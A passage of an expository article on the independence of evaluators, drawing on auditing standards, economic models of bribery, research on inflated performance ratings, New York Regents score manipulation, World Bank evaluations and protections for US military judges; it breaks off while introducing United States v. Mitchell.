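# Independence of evaluators who rate the teams they oversee

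## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is a person or body whose ratings or findings have consequences for those it assesses. Auditors, judges, safety inspectors and managers who grade staff are all evaluators. Roughly speaking, an evaluator is independent when people with a stake in a finding cannot punish the evaluator for an honest one or reward it for a false one.

Suppose a manager at a software company has led a team for two years and must now rate its one big project, which failed. The rating will determine the team's bonuses. It will also go to the manager's director, who approved the project and decides in the spring whether to promote the manager. If the manager writes that the project failed, the director will ask who was running it. The manager would be better off writing that the project met most of its goals, even though nobody has threatened the manager or offered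 anything.

### Two directions of power

The manager has power over the team because the rating decides its bonuses. The director has power over the manager by controlling the manager's promotion, and so do the team members, who can resign, complain, or work less hard after a low rating. Independence concerns only power over the evaluator, whether held by the evaluated party (the person, team or organisation being assessed) or by that party's superiors.

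An evaluator can have a lot of independence and little authority, or the reverse. A product tester at a consumer magazine cannot take a kettle off the market, but the kettle's maker cannot fire the tester, so the tester is independent with hardly any authority. A consultant who certifies factories may have the authority to close one but lose the contract by doing so.

The more a finding can harm the evaluated party, the more that party will offer to change it. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) models this for bribery. An inspector who catches an offender can report him, which brings a fine *f*, or take a bribe *b* to keep quiet. Any bribe between zero and *f* leaves both of them better off. If they split the saving according to the inspector's bargaining power λ, a number between 0 and 1, then *b* = λ*f*. With a fine of $10,000 and λ at 0.7, the bribe is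 $7,000, and doubling the fine doubles the bribe. Giving an evaluator more authority without more protection therefore increases what the evaluated party will offer for the evaluator's silence.

Bribery harms other people because it lowers the average penalty for an offence, so more people will find one worth committing. In the same worked example, inspectors catch 11% of offenders, so an offence costs an offender $1,100 on average if the inspectors are honest and $770 if they take bribes.

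### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

Government auditors have had to define independence carefully because they may share an employer with the bodies they report on. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the rules for American government audits in *Government Auditing Standards*, which auditors call the Yellow Book. The main changes in the current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), concern quality management, and the treatment of independence is largely unchanged. *Professional Standards Update No. 101, April Through June 2026* (Dalkin, Bingham and Gardner, 2026) recorded no further update in that quarter.

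GAO divides independence into two parts. Auditors have independence of mind when no influence compromises their professional judgement, so that they can act with integrity, objectivity and scepticism. They have independence in appearance when no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that those qualities had been compromised.

The definition includes independence in appearance because nobody can observe independence of mind. The manager in the example may be honest, but a reader of the rating cannot tell. GAO judges appearance from the viewpoint of a hypothetical third party who has the skill to judge the auditor's work and weighs all the facts the auditor knows or should know, including any safeguards. A threat is unacceptable if it could affect the auditor's judgement or lead that third party to doubt the auditor. If no safeguard reduces the threat to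 an acceptable level, the auditor should decline or stop the work. GAO makes an exception for auditors who are legally required to continue, but they must disclose the problem in their report.

No evaluator is independent of everybody, since someone has to commission the work. GAO requires auditors to be independent of the party responsible for the subject of the audit. If a legislature orders an audit of an executive agency, this rule requires the auditors to be independent of the agency but not of the legislature.

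### The threats in the Yellow Book

GAO requires auditors to look for seven kinds of threat to their independence, and to assess them both individually and together because their effects can add up.

| Threat | What may bend the finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The evaluator's money, career or reputation depends on it | An auditor is negotiating for a job with the body under audit |
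| Self-review | The evaluator did, directed or answers for the work | An audit firm reports on a financial system that it designed |
| Bias | The evaluator has political, ideological or social convictions about the matter | An auditor has strong preconceptions about the aims of a programme |
| Familiarity | The evaluator has a close or long acquaintance with the evaluated party | An auditor's spouse is a senior manager at the audited agency |
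| Undue influence | Someone with power over the evaluator's job, pay, access or report applies pressure | An outsider threatens to replace the auditor over a disagreement about the report |
| Management participation | The evaluator helps to run the evaluated party | An auditor has a vote on the audited body's board |
| Structural | The evaluator's office sits in the wrong place in the organisation | An audit office reports to the head of the department that it audits |

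Undue influence is easily confused with a structural threat, but only undue influence requires someone to act, such as by making a phone call or cutting a budget. The auditors in the last row face a structural threat even if they never hear from the department head, because they know who decides on their next post.

An earlier edition of the Yellow Book, in its chapter *General Standards*, grouped threats to independence more broadly, into personal, external and organizational impairments. These broader categories are useful for deciding whether to replace the auditor. Doing so removes a personal impairment, such as a marriage or a job offer, but not an organizational one, because the next auditor will report to the same department head.

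The manager with the failed project faces nearly every threat in the table. The promotion creates a self-interest threat, and two years of directing the work create self-review and familiarity threats. The manager and the team also answer to the same director. GAO holds that no safeguard can sufficiently reduce the management participation threat once auditors take on management responsibilities for the body they audit. By that standard, no manager could audit their own team. Companies aren't bound by this rule when they rate staff, and they usually ask the manager because the manager has seen the work.

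### Structural protection, integrity, disclosure and reputation

A structural protection is a rule or arrangement that limits what interested parties can do to or for an evaluator, whatever the evaluator's character. GAO gives examples for government audit offices. The office may belong to a different branch or level of government from the body it audits, as when a legislature's auditors examine an executive programme. Alternatively, voters may elect the office's head, or a legislature may appoint the head and retain the power to remove them.

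An office with none of these can still qualify if the constitution or a statute gives it a whole set of protections:

- The audited body cannot abolish the office.
- If the head of the office loses the post, the agency must report the removal and the reasons to the legislature.
- The audited body cannot interfere with the start, scope, timing or completion of an audit.
- It cannot interfere with the findings, or with how and when the office reports them.
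- The office reports regularly to the legislature or another independent governing body.
- The office alone hires, promotes and dismisses its staff.
- The office has access to the records and officials it needs.

GAO treats internal auditors, who work for the management of the organisation they examine, as structurally independent only for reports inside that organisation, and only if they meet certain conditions. For example, their head must answer to the top of the organisation and sit outside the line management of the unit under audit.

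Employers cannot inspect integrity in advance, and they have to find it again at every appointment. This makes it hard to replace the elaborate arrangements above by simply appointing honest people, even though a manager with enough integrity will write "failed" and accept the consequences. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) gave an economist's reason for looking at circumstances first. He proposed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different benefits and costs. That surely understates character, but benefits and costs are the part of the problem that an institution can change.

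Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives an example of how disclosure can lead to stronger protection. GAO asks its analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks, and an auditor enrolled in a federal small-business loan programme should not audit that programme. Once the attestation reveals the loan, giving the audit to someone else removes the conflict. Disclosure is weak if nobody acts on it, and in some experiments advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

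Concern for reputation can keep an evaluator strict even when it has a financial reason to be lenient. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how local audit offices treat their largest clients, which bring in the most fees, and found evidence that the offices are stricter with them. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to get a "going concern" report, in which the auditor warns that the company may not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that give a company room to manage its reported earnings. The study attributes these results to auditors protecting their reputations. But reputation can only keep an evaluator strict if a lenient report eventually comes to light and the people who choose the evaluator mind when it does. If the evaluated parties do the choosing, a reputation for leniency may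 bring in business.

### A model of the decision to soften

A small calculation in Becker's style shows what the different protections do. An evaluator sees a bad result and can report it or soften it. Softening brings a gain *B*, which may be a bribe or a renewed contract, or just the promotion that an honest report would have cost. With probability *p* a later check exposes the softening, and the evaluator then suffers a loss *L*. If the evaluator cares only about the average outcome, softening pays when

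*B* > *p* × *L*.

If *B* = $100,000, *L* = $400,000 and *p* = 0.1, the expected loss is $40,000, so softening is worth $60,000 on average. The table shows the effect of changing first *p* and then *B*, with *L* fixed.

| *B* | *p* | *p* × *L* | Average net gain from softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.1 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.3 | $120,000 | −$20,000 |
| $30,000 | 0.3 | $120,000 | −$90,000 |
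| $30,000 | 0.1 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |

With the larger gain, softening a rating is a bad bet once the chance of exposure, *p*, passes 0.25. Cutting the gain to $30,000 lowers that threshold to 0.075. Raising *p* to 0.3 is therefore enough to make softening a bad bet, and so is cutting the gain, even if checks stay as rare as they were at the start.

Most of the protections above change one of these quantities. If an audit office controls its own promotions, the audited body has less to offer or withhold, so *B* falls. A back-check, which independently remeasures a sample of the evaluator's work, raises *p*. Fines and dismissal for misconduct raise *L*. So does a bond that the evaluator forfeits if caught, an idea that Polinsky and Shavell trace to a 1974 article by Becker and George Stigler.

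In theory, doubling *L* deters as much as doubling *p*, but in practice *L* soon reaches a limit because people can lose only what they have. If *B* is $100,000 and *p* is 0.1, *L* would have to exceed $1 million for the expected loss to outweigh *B*. Becker also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained it.

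The size of *p* depends on the checker, who must also be independent. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that the people who detect bribery do not take bribes. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator already has a bad result, but an evaluated party may be able to keep the evaluator from getting one. GAO's examples of undue influence include outsiders who narrow the scope of an audit, interfere with the choice of transactions to examine, or allow too little time.

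A larger omission is bias that the evaluator does not notice. After two years on the project, the manager remembers its difficulties and may sincerely believe that "met most of its goals" is fair. Experiments have found this kind of bias in people who were trying to be impartial. Such a manager never compares *B* with *p* × *L*, so a heavier penalty makes no difference. Removing the manager's stake should still help, because the stake biases the judgement. A back-check also helps, since it can correct the finding even when it deters nobody.

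The formula also doesn't cover evaluators who are too harsh. A manager may want to get rid of someone, and an inspector may fear blame for a missed fault more than blame for a false alarm. Attempts to stop softening can make this worse, for example if an employer pays evaluators a reward for every failure they report. In Polinsky and Shavell's version of the calculation, an exposed evaluator also hands back the gain, so softening is profitable only if (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L* is larger than the reward. With the first set of numbers, this is $90,000 − $40,000 = $50,000, so a reward of $50,000 is enough to stop softening.

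The same evaluator could also profit by reporting that a successful team failed. If checks catch false failures as often as false successes, and the penalty is the same, then inventing a failure earns $50,000 nine times in ten and costs $400,000 the tenth time, for an average profit of $5,000. Polinsky and Shavell proved that, outside a special case in their model, the best reward either prevents the framing of innocent people but lets bribery continue, or ends bribery but leaves innocent people open to framing and extortion.

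Failing teams that did well also weakens their reason to do well. In the example with the $10,000 fine, bribery had already cut the average cost of committing an offence from $1,100 to $770. Extortion of innocent people cuts the extra cost of offending to $539, because people who obey the law now pay too. Protection from dismissal doesn't help, because it protects unfair evaluators as much as honest ones. A back-check can help if it samples bad ratings as well as good ones.

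## Why managers soften ratings of their own teams

To rate a team, a manager has to observe its work, remember it, judge how good it was and decide what rating to record. The recorded rating may differ from the manager's judgement. Fredholm (1998), in *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, points out that laboratory experiments on rating usually miss the decision about what to record. A student who rates a stranger on videotape has little reason to record anything but an honest opinion, whereas a manager may have several reasons to record something else.

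### From observation to record

The interests of the team and the manager can influence a rating before the manager starts writing it. The manager of the failed software project could not watch ten people all day, so he or she relied on progress reports the team had written and demonstrations it had rehearsed. The manager also directed the work, so any judgement of the project is partly a judgement of the manager, which is known as the self-review threat.

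Suppose a manager privately concludes that a project failed and that several people did poor work. Recording this has disadvantages that fall mostly on the manager, who answers to the director for the team's results and has to keep working with the people who got low ratings. The benefit of an accurate record goes mostly to the rest of the company.

Managers also compete for their teams' pay and promotions. Suppose two managers lead equally good teams of ten, and their division splits a $100,000 bonus pool in proportion to each team's total rating points. Honest ratings average 3 out of 5, so each team gets 30 points and $50,000. If one manager raises the average to 4.5, that team has 45 of the 75 points and gets $60,000. Inflating increases a team's share whatever the other manager does, so both managers have a reason to inflate. If both raise their averages to 4.5, each team gets $50,000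 again, but two average teams are now rated excellent.

Executives have been open about such motives. Clinton Longenecker, Henry Sims and Dennis Gioia interviewed 60 of them for a study published in 1987. According to Fredholm, the executives generally felt entitled to distort ratings and did not see this as an error, because it helped them manage people. One of their main reasons was to avoid unnecessary conflict, and many had inflated the rating of a subordinate with whom they had recently had difficulties. Managers also inflated ratings to reward people they liked or to encourage loyalty, and sometimes marked down a rebellious subordinate who had performed well. In *Delving into the Dark Side*, Gioia and Longenecker (1994) described the evaluation of executives themselves as the most politicised event of all.

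### How far stakes raise ratings

Interviews can show that managers have these motives, but not how much the motives affect ratings. To measure the effect, researchers have compared ratings given for administrative purposes, such as pay or promotion, with ratings given only for research or staff development. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, combined 22 such experiments with a total sample of 57,775. After correction for the unreliability of ratings, the administrative ratings were 0.32 standard deviations higher. An average administrative rating would therefore fall at roughly the 63rd percentile of the other ratings.

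The gap was larger in conditions that resembled ordinary management:

| Comparison | Larger gap (standard deviations) | Smaller gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Workplaces, 0.41 | Laboratories, 0.09 |
| Raters | Members of organisations, 0.50 | Students, 0.22 |
| Direction | Superiors rating subordinates, 0.40 | Subordinates rating superiors, 0.09 |

These breakdowns rest on few studies, with only six in the laboratory group. Three studies supplied 92% of the total sample, so Jawahar and Williams weighted every study equally to keep the largest from dominating the result. The effect still varied widely. They estimated that the true effect ranges from −0.46 to 1.11 across settings, so stakes probably leave ratings unchanged in some workplaces and lower them in others.

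The comparison measures only the extra leniency that appears when ratings have consequences. If managers also flatter their staff in confidential research ratings, their total leniency is larger. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the manager's own interest, since a manager may inflate a rating out of sympathy for someone who needs the pay rise.

### Facing the person rated

Some of the pressure to soften ratings comes from having to deliver them in person. *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal* (Meyer, Kay and French, 1981; first published 1965) reported a study of 92 employees at General Electric. Each employee had one interview with the manager about performance and salary, and another about plans for improvement. Employees tended to become defensive when managers criticised them, and those who were criticised most made less progress on their goals over the next few weeks.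 They may have been struggling already, so the study does not prove that the criticism held them back, but its findings explain why a manager might expect an honest interview to go badly.

Meyer and his co-authors concluded that a manager should not judge and coach an employee in the same conversation, because someone defending a pay rise cannot be expected to discuss their weaknesses. Holding two interviews can improve the coaching, but it does less to improve the rating, since the same manager still writes it and has to give it to the employee.

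Klimoski and Inks (1990), in *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, tested how the prospect of a feedback meeting affects ratings. Some raters expected to give a subordinate feedback face to face, some in writing and some not at all. Some also saw the subordinate's self-assessment, which was either favourable or unfavourable. Raters who expected a meeting gave significantly higher ratings than those who expected to give no feedback. Ratings were also highest after favourable self-assessments and lowest after unfavourable ones. Many companies ask staff to assess themselves before the manager does, which gives confident employees an easy way to raise their ratings.

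Later experiments found that raters softened their ratings of weak performers. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played the supervisor of a fictitious clerical worker. When the work was moderately poor, the students rated it more leniently if they expected to give feedback or had seen a self-rating, and most leniently if both applied. When the work was very good, neither made a significant difference. *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), an experiment with 261 undergraduates, found the same asymmetry for self-assessments.

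A manager who raises only some ratings hides more information than one who raises them all equally. Suppose four people deserve ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If their manager adds a point to each, readers can still see who did best and who did worst. If the manager instead raises only the bottom two, to 3, the ratings become 3, 3, 3 and 4, and readers can't tell which of the first three needs help or should not get the next promotion.

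The raters in the two later experiments were students who would never have to work with the person they rated. Stakes had much less effect in laboratories than in workplaces, so these experiments may understate the effect of a real meeting.

### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Managers differ in how generously they rate and in what they notice and value. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, measured how much of a rating depends on who gives it, using two data sets of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager received ratings on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also rated themselves. Roughly, the researchers treated what the raters agreed on as the manager's performance, and one rater's tendency to score all three aspects high or low as an effect of that rater.

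Raters' own tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance (the spread in the ratings) in one data set and 53% in the other. The performance of the person rated accounted for only 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. Newer ratings by supervisors alone, covering 734 employees in two samples, show a similar split, with at least 49% of the variance related to the rater and at least 27% to general performance. *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, a 2024 article, concludes that a hiring test that predicts performance well will look weak if employers check it against ratings that mostly reflect something else.

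Variance caused by raters does not measure softening. If every manager added a full point to every rating, the average would be a point too high but the variance would not change. The ratings that Scullen and his colleagues used were also for development only, so raters differed this much even with no pay at stake. Some of the differences may be informative, because a boss and a peer see different parts of someone's work. Researchers still disagree about this. Scullen and his colleagues found that a rater's position mattered little, while *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* argued the opposite.

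When an employer compares the ratings of two people from different teams, the gap may mostly reflect differences between their managers. Companies have tried to fix this while still having managers rate their own teams.

### Calibration meetings and forced distributions

In a calibration meeting, managers of similar teams compare their proposed ratings, often with a more senior manager leading, and adjust those that look out of line. This can limit how much managers inflate ratings to compete for the bonus pool, because each manager sees the others' ratings and can ask for evidence. A manager who rates a weak team as excellent is also more likely to be found out.

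The meeting works less well for checking a single rating. The other managers usually haven't seen the work, so they have to judge how well their colleague argues for it. They also have their own ratings to defend, and two managers can quietly agree not to challenge each other. A manager who expects the meeting to take off half a point can add half a point beforehand. If all the managers are equally lenient, no rating looks out of line and the meeting changes nothing. The meeting also can't easily correct favouritism, because lowering all of a generous manager's ratings corrects for general generosity but leaves a favourite just as far ahead of everyone else.

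A forced distribution sets the share of people who may receive each rating. General Electric made the practice famous under Jack Welch, with a top 20%, a middle 70% and a bottom 10%. Because the shares are fixed, the average rating can't rise, and managers have to name somebody as weak.

But the share of poor performers varies from team to team. Suppose 10% of a company's staff are poor performers, scattered at random across teams of ten. Only 39% of teams will have exactly one, matching a quota of one per team. About 35% will have none, so their managers must label an adequate person as poor. The remaining 26% will have two or more, and their managers can rate all but one of them as adequate. Applying the quota to a division of several hundred people makes these errors much smaller relative to the division's size, but then someone has to compare people across teams, which again requires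 a calibration meeting.

A quota also lets the manager decide the order of names, so it doesn't protect a rebellious subordinate from being ranked last. It gives colleagues a reason not to help each other. It is no use for judging a whole project, because ranking the engineers against each other doesn't show whether the software worked.

Some employers have switched to forced-choice forms, on which the rater picks between descriptions that sound equally flattering without knowing which ones raise the score. Jawahar and Williams found that stakes affected ratings less on these forms (an effect of 0.18) than on ordinary scales (0.34), but with only three forced-choice studies, the difference could easily be chance.

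### Second reviewers

Many employers have the manager's own superior review each rating. Some of the executives interviewed in 1987 said managers were less likely to distort a rating if they believed their superiors would seriously scrutinise it.

Experiments suggest that review works only if the rater does not know what the reviewer wants. In *Effects of Rater Accountability*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 undergraduates rate videotapes of good and poor work. Some expected to justify their ratings to the experimenter, and the others rated anonymously. The first group paid more attention, took better notes, and were the most accurate when nobody had hinted at the ratings wanted. But among students who had heard that earlier ratings were too low, those who expected to justify their ratings were more likely to inflate them. Fredholm describes a 1994 experiment with the opposite pressure,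 in which students became less accurate after hearing that their superior thought the performance was poor.

In Fredholm's own experiment, women studying psychology watched a 15-minute lecture by a teaching assistant and expected to discuss their ratings with the assistant. Some also expected a faculty member to review the ratings, and others expected to explain them to the faculty member in person. The students did not know what the faculty member thought of the lecture. The more they had to answer to the faculty member, the closer the overall level of their ratings came to that of expert raters.

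The manager of the failed project is in a different position, because the director who would review the rating also approved the project. The manager knows which rating the director would prefer, so the director's review may only add pressure to soften it.

### When strangers mark the exam

For years, New York State's Regents exams had a second review that made matters worse. High-school students must reach set scores in five core subjects to graduate. Until a reform that took full effect in 2013, teachers at a student's own school marked the papers. The important cutoffs were 55 and 65 out of 100. In maths and science, state rules required a second marking of any paper that scored from 60 to 64, with different teachers rating the open questions. Because the rule covered papers that had just missed 65 but not those that had just reached it, a second marking could raise a student to a pass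 but would hardly ever fail one.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) estimated how often teachers in New York City raised students' exam scores to reach the cutoffs of 55 and 65. Scores should form a smooth curve, so the researchers fitted one to the scores away from the cutoffs and compared it with the actual counts nearby. They found too few scores just below each cutoff and too many at or just above it. By this estimate, teachers inflated about 44% of the core exams that would have fallen just short between 2004 and 2010, or nearly 6% of all core exams. One more point on an essay could lift a student from 63 to 67. The state marked younger pupils' exams centrally, and those scores showed no jump at their cutoffs, although the exams also carried high stakes.

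Formal incentives explain little of this leniency. In a randomised trial, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Their teachers inflated 41% of marginal papers, against 44% in schools without the bonus. Schools the city graded D or F inflated about as many as those it graded A or B. Before federal and city systems held schools accountable for their results, the rate was higher, at 60%. Dee and colleagues conclude that an important motive was teachers' wish to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

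This suggests that removing bonuses may not be enough to protect ratings. In the earlier model, the gain from softening, *B*, was a bribe, a contract or a promotion. For these teachers it was apparently the relief of not failing a student, which no change to the pay scheme would have removed. The practice also depended on who did the marking. A department's rate of inflation carried over from one three-year period to the next when the same teachers stayed, but the old rate predicted almost nothing when all of them had left.

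In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* published analyses of the suspicious scores. The state banned re-scoring that May and later barred teachers from marking their own students' exams. New York City tried central marking in about half its high schools in June 2012, then extended it to all of them. The table shows the share of marginal papers that teachers inflated at the 65 cutoff, by then the one that mattered.

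| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | Own school marks, re-scoring common |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | Own school marks, no re-scoring |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% | Central marking in trial schools only |

By June 2013 every school used central marking, and the inflation had disappeared. Most of the fall came from the ban on re-scoring, though bad publicity may have helped. The rest disappeared only when teachers from other schools did the marking. The two groups of schools were similar before the trial and differed sharply in 2012, so this is unusually good evidence for outside evaluators. Dee and colleagues caution that central marking alone might not have been enough, since no school had it while the state still allowed re-scoring.

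### Outside ratings of World Bank projects

The people who run a development project hold most of the evidence about it, as with the failed software project. This makes it harder for an outsider to rate than an exam paper, which contains everything the marker needs. When a World Bank project ends, the department responsible for it writes a completion report and rates the results. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), the Bank's evaluation office, then reviews the report and gives its own rating on the same criteria.

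The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) reviews the team's rating of every completed project, and finished 307 such reviews in the 2025 financial year, according to its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025). A team therefore knows that somebody will check its rating. But the reviewers work at their desks, from the team's own report and an interview with its last leader. They can catch a rating that the report's evidence does not support, although a problem the report leaves out is much harder to catch.

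A visit to the project can find such things but costs more. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) also carried out field evaluations for about a fifth of the Bank's portfolio, according to Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group* (2017).

Teams can also influence a project's rating through the objectives they set for it. The Bank's outcome rating depends on how far a project met the objectives set at the start or formally changed later (Independent Evaluation Group, 2024). A modest objective is easier to meet, so a project can earn a good rating without achieving much. An earlier review by the Independent Evaluation Group (2021) examined how the choice of indicators and targets affects ratings, and concluded that readers need both the ratings and evidence of what changed in the countries concerned.

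The timing of reports can also mislead. In the 2024 review, projects whose evaluations came soon after closure tended to have higher ratings than those whose evaluations came late. Troubled projects may take longer to write up, so this pattern need not involve manipulation. Either way, the average rating for the most recent years can look better than it will once the late reports arrive.

Outside ratings have had a drawback at the World Bank. Managers watch the gap between a team's rating and the Independent Evaluation Group's (IEG's), which staff call the "disconnect". A team can narrow the gap by writing a more honest report or one that is hard to mark down. IEG's *Self-Evaluation and Learning* advised managers to pay less attention to ratings and the disconnect, and to show staff that learning and results for clients matter. IEG had studied the whole self-evaluation system in 2016, and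 its summary, *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base*, reported that most staff did not see the system as a source of timely, credible and comprehensive information.

IEG rates the World Bank's work independently, but the Bank's managers don't have to accept its recommendations. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* described an IEG complaint that managers had failed to act on most of them.

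### The case for leniency

The best argument for leaving ratings with managers is that they know the work. The manager of a failed project may know that a supplier went bankrupt halfway through, or that one engineer kept it running for a year. An outsider reading the final report may never learn either fact. Some of what looks like softening to an outsider could be a fair allowance for bad luck.

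The Regents teachers seem to have used such knowledge when deciding which students to help. Within a school, they were less likely to lift a marginal paper if the student had a record of poor behaviour or many absences. The exam was supposed to measure algebra or history, though a teacher might defend this as rewarding effort. Black and Hispanic students with marginal scores also got this help less often, partly because of the schools they attended. Other differences between students may explain some of the rest. Even so, an evaluator who has discretion to be lenient can use it to favour some people over others.

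Leniency may also keep employees motivated. Fredholm cites a 1986 study by Jone Pearce and Lyman Porter, in which employees rated "satisfactory" became less committed to their organisation after it introduced formal appraisals, and stayed that way. Most people think they are better than satisfactory, so a manager who writes "good" instead may keep an employee motivated, even if the rating is less accurate.

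The long-run results from New York support both sides. Dee and colleagues estimate that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating from high school by about 17 percentage points, a large benefit from one or two marks for someone close to dropping out. But it lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. The researchers suggest that students who passed this way moved on without a solid grasp of the introductory material, so a retake might have helped them more.

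Much of the case for leniency concerns what a manager knows and how the manager talks to people, and neither requires the manager to decide the rating that others will rely on. A manager can tell an outside reviewer about the bankrupt supplier, and can be gentle in a coaching conversation that has no bearing on pay. New York took only exam marking away from students' own teachers and gave it to teachers from other schools. The students' own teachers still taught them and graded their coursework. Separating the roles never works completely, because employees will find out how the outsider rated them and may still blame the manager. It also costs money, and an employer may reasonably decide that tolerating some inflation in ordinary annual reviews is cheaper.

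## Laws against rating judges' work

An employer can tolerate some inflation in its annual reviews, but a biased court ruling can deprive someone of their liberty or income. Some judges work for an organisation with an interest in their cases. The US Navy employs judges who try its sailors, and the Social Security Administration employs judges who hear appeals against its refusals to pay benefits. If such an employer also rates its judges' work, a judge may fear that ruling against it will hurt their chances of promotion.

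Some laws bar certain people from writing a judge's appraisal, some bar appraisals from covering the judge's decisions, and a few ban appraisals altogether. Civilian courts mostly rely on tenure instead, because a judge whose job and salary are secure until a set date has less to fear from anyone's opinion. In the earlier model of softening, an appraisal is one way for an interested party to deliver the gain *B*. Banning appraisals prevents this, but an employer can still transfer judges who lack tenure or stop assigning them cases.

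### The commander who orders the trial

A court-martial is a military criminal trial. In the United States, a commander known as the convening authority orders the trial and chooses its members, service personnel who act like a jury. The commander is responsible for discipline and may already have concluded that the accused is guilty. The judge, the military lawyers and many of the members are officers too, and their promotion depends on written appraisals called fitness reports.

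Congress created the post of military judge in 1968 and put the judges under the Judge Advocate General, the chief lawyer of their service, rather than the commanders who order trials. Two articles of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute that governs the American armed forces, also restrict fitness reports. The table is based on the text that the Government Publishing Office issued in August 2025.

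| Person at the trial | What a fitness report may not do | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Cover the judge's performance as a judge | The convening authority and the convening authority's staff |
| Member | Consider or evaluate how the member carried out that duty | Everyone subject to the code |
| Lawyer | Give a lower rating for zeal in representing a client | Everyone subject to the code |

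The rule for judges comes from Article 26, titled *Military judge of a general or special court-martial* in the U.S. Code. It does not bind the Judge Advocate General, who can still report on judges. It also covers only judicial work, so it does not stop a convening authority from reporting on other duties that judges take on with the Judge Advocate General's approval.

Congress tightened the article in a 2016 act that took effect in January 2019. Before then, the ban did not apply if the president or the secretary of the service had convened the court. The act also requires judges' assignments to last for "appropriate minimum periods", although the president's regulations can set the length and allow exceptions.

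Article 37, the U.S. Code's *Command influence* provision, contains the rules for members and lawyers. The rule for members is easier to enforce because any mention of their service at the trial breaks it. The rule for lawyers depends on motive. If a superior calls a defence lawyer abrasive, it is hard to prove that the word refers to a tough cross-examination.

Article 37 protects judges, though its rule on reports does not name them. No convening authority or other commanding officer may censure, reprimand or admonish a judge over a verdict, a sentence or anything else the judge does in running the trial. Nobody subject to the code may try to coerce a court-martial, or use unauthorised means to influence its verdict or sentence.

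The exceptions allow commanders to hold general courses on military justice. They also allow statements about crime, or about a particular offence, that do not advocate a particular outcome "or do not relate to a particular accused". The "or" makes it unclear whether a commander may call for heavy sentences in general without naming anyone. A senior commander may discuss with a junior one how to deal with an alleged offence, but may not direct the result.

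Under a clause that Congress added to Article 37 in 2019, an appeal court can overturn a verdict or sentence because of a violation of the article only if the violation materially prejudiced the accused's substantial rights. An accused person who proves that a commander rebuked the judge may therefore still lose the appeal.

### Can a ban on reports replace tenure?

In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), two Marines who had pleaded guilty to crimes argued before the US Supreme Court that the constitutional right to due process required military judges to have a fixed term of office, however short. Neither claimed that his own judge was biased. Their objection was that a Judge Advocate General could make an officer a judge and then reassign him at any time.

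The Marines lost, and no justice dissented from the result. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion started from the deference that courts give Congress on military matters. The Marines had to show that the case for fixed terms was "so extraordinarily weighty" that it overcame the balance Congress had struck. The long history of American courts-martial, which had operated for over 200 years without tenured judges, weakened their case. A commission set up by Congress in 1983 had also recommended against guaranteed terms.

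Rehnquist wrote that a fixed term is only a means to independence, and that the code already protected military judges from commanders. It placed them under Judge Advocates General, who "have no interest in the outcome of a particular court-martial", and it barred hostile reports and reprimands. The Court of Military Appeals, whose civilian judges served 15-year terms, oversaw the system.

Rehnquist wrote that Article 26 kept any commanding officer from reporting on a judge's judicial work, but the text covered only the convening authority and staff. The Court of Military Appeals had closed part of this gap. In *United States v. Mabe* (1991), it held that the Judge Advocate General of the Navy could not rate judges on whether their sentences were appropriate. In *United States v. Graf* (1992), it held that a Judge Advocate General could not transfer or decertify a judge over the appropriateness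 of the judge's sentences.

Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought only history could justify it. He wrote that nobody would accept these protections as enough in a state where serious crimes were tried by judges whom the governor could remove at will. In a civilian court, he argued, "mere formal prohibitions" would not be enough, and due process would require tenure.

Scalia's point limits what *Weiss* can show about evaluators in general. The Marines' failure to meet an unusually heavy burden does not establish that a ban on reports protects a judge as well as tenure does. The 2016 act has since moved military judges a little closer to what the Marines wanted by requiring assignments of a minimum length.

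### The Navy's fitness reports

The reasoning in *Weiss* depends heavily on the Judge Advocate General having no stake in the case. *United States v. Mitchell* tested this. Mitchell, a serviceman, had pleaded guilty in 1992 to theft, indecent assault and other offences, and received a bad-conduct discharge. His lawyer told the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review that its judges could not be independent because the Judge Advocate General of the Navy signed their fitness reports, so the judges had to rule on their own appraisal system.

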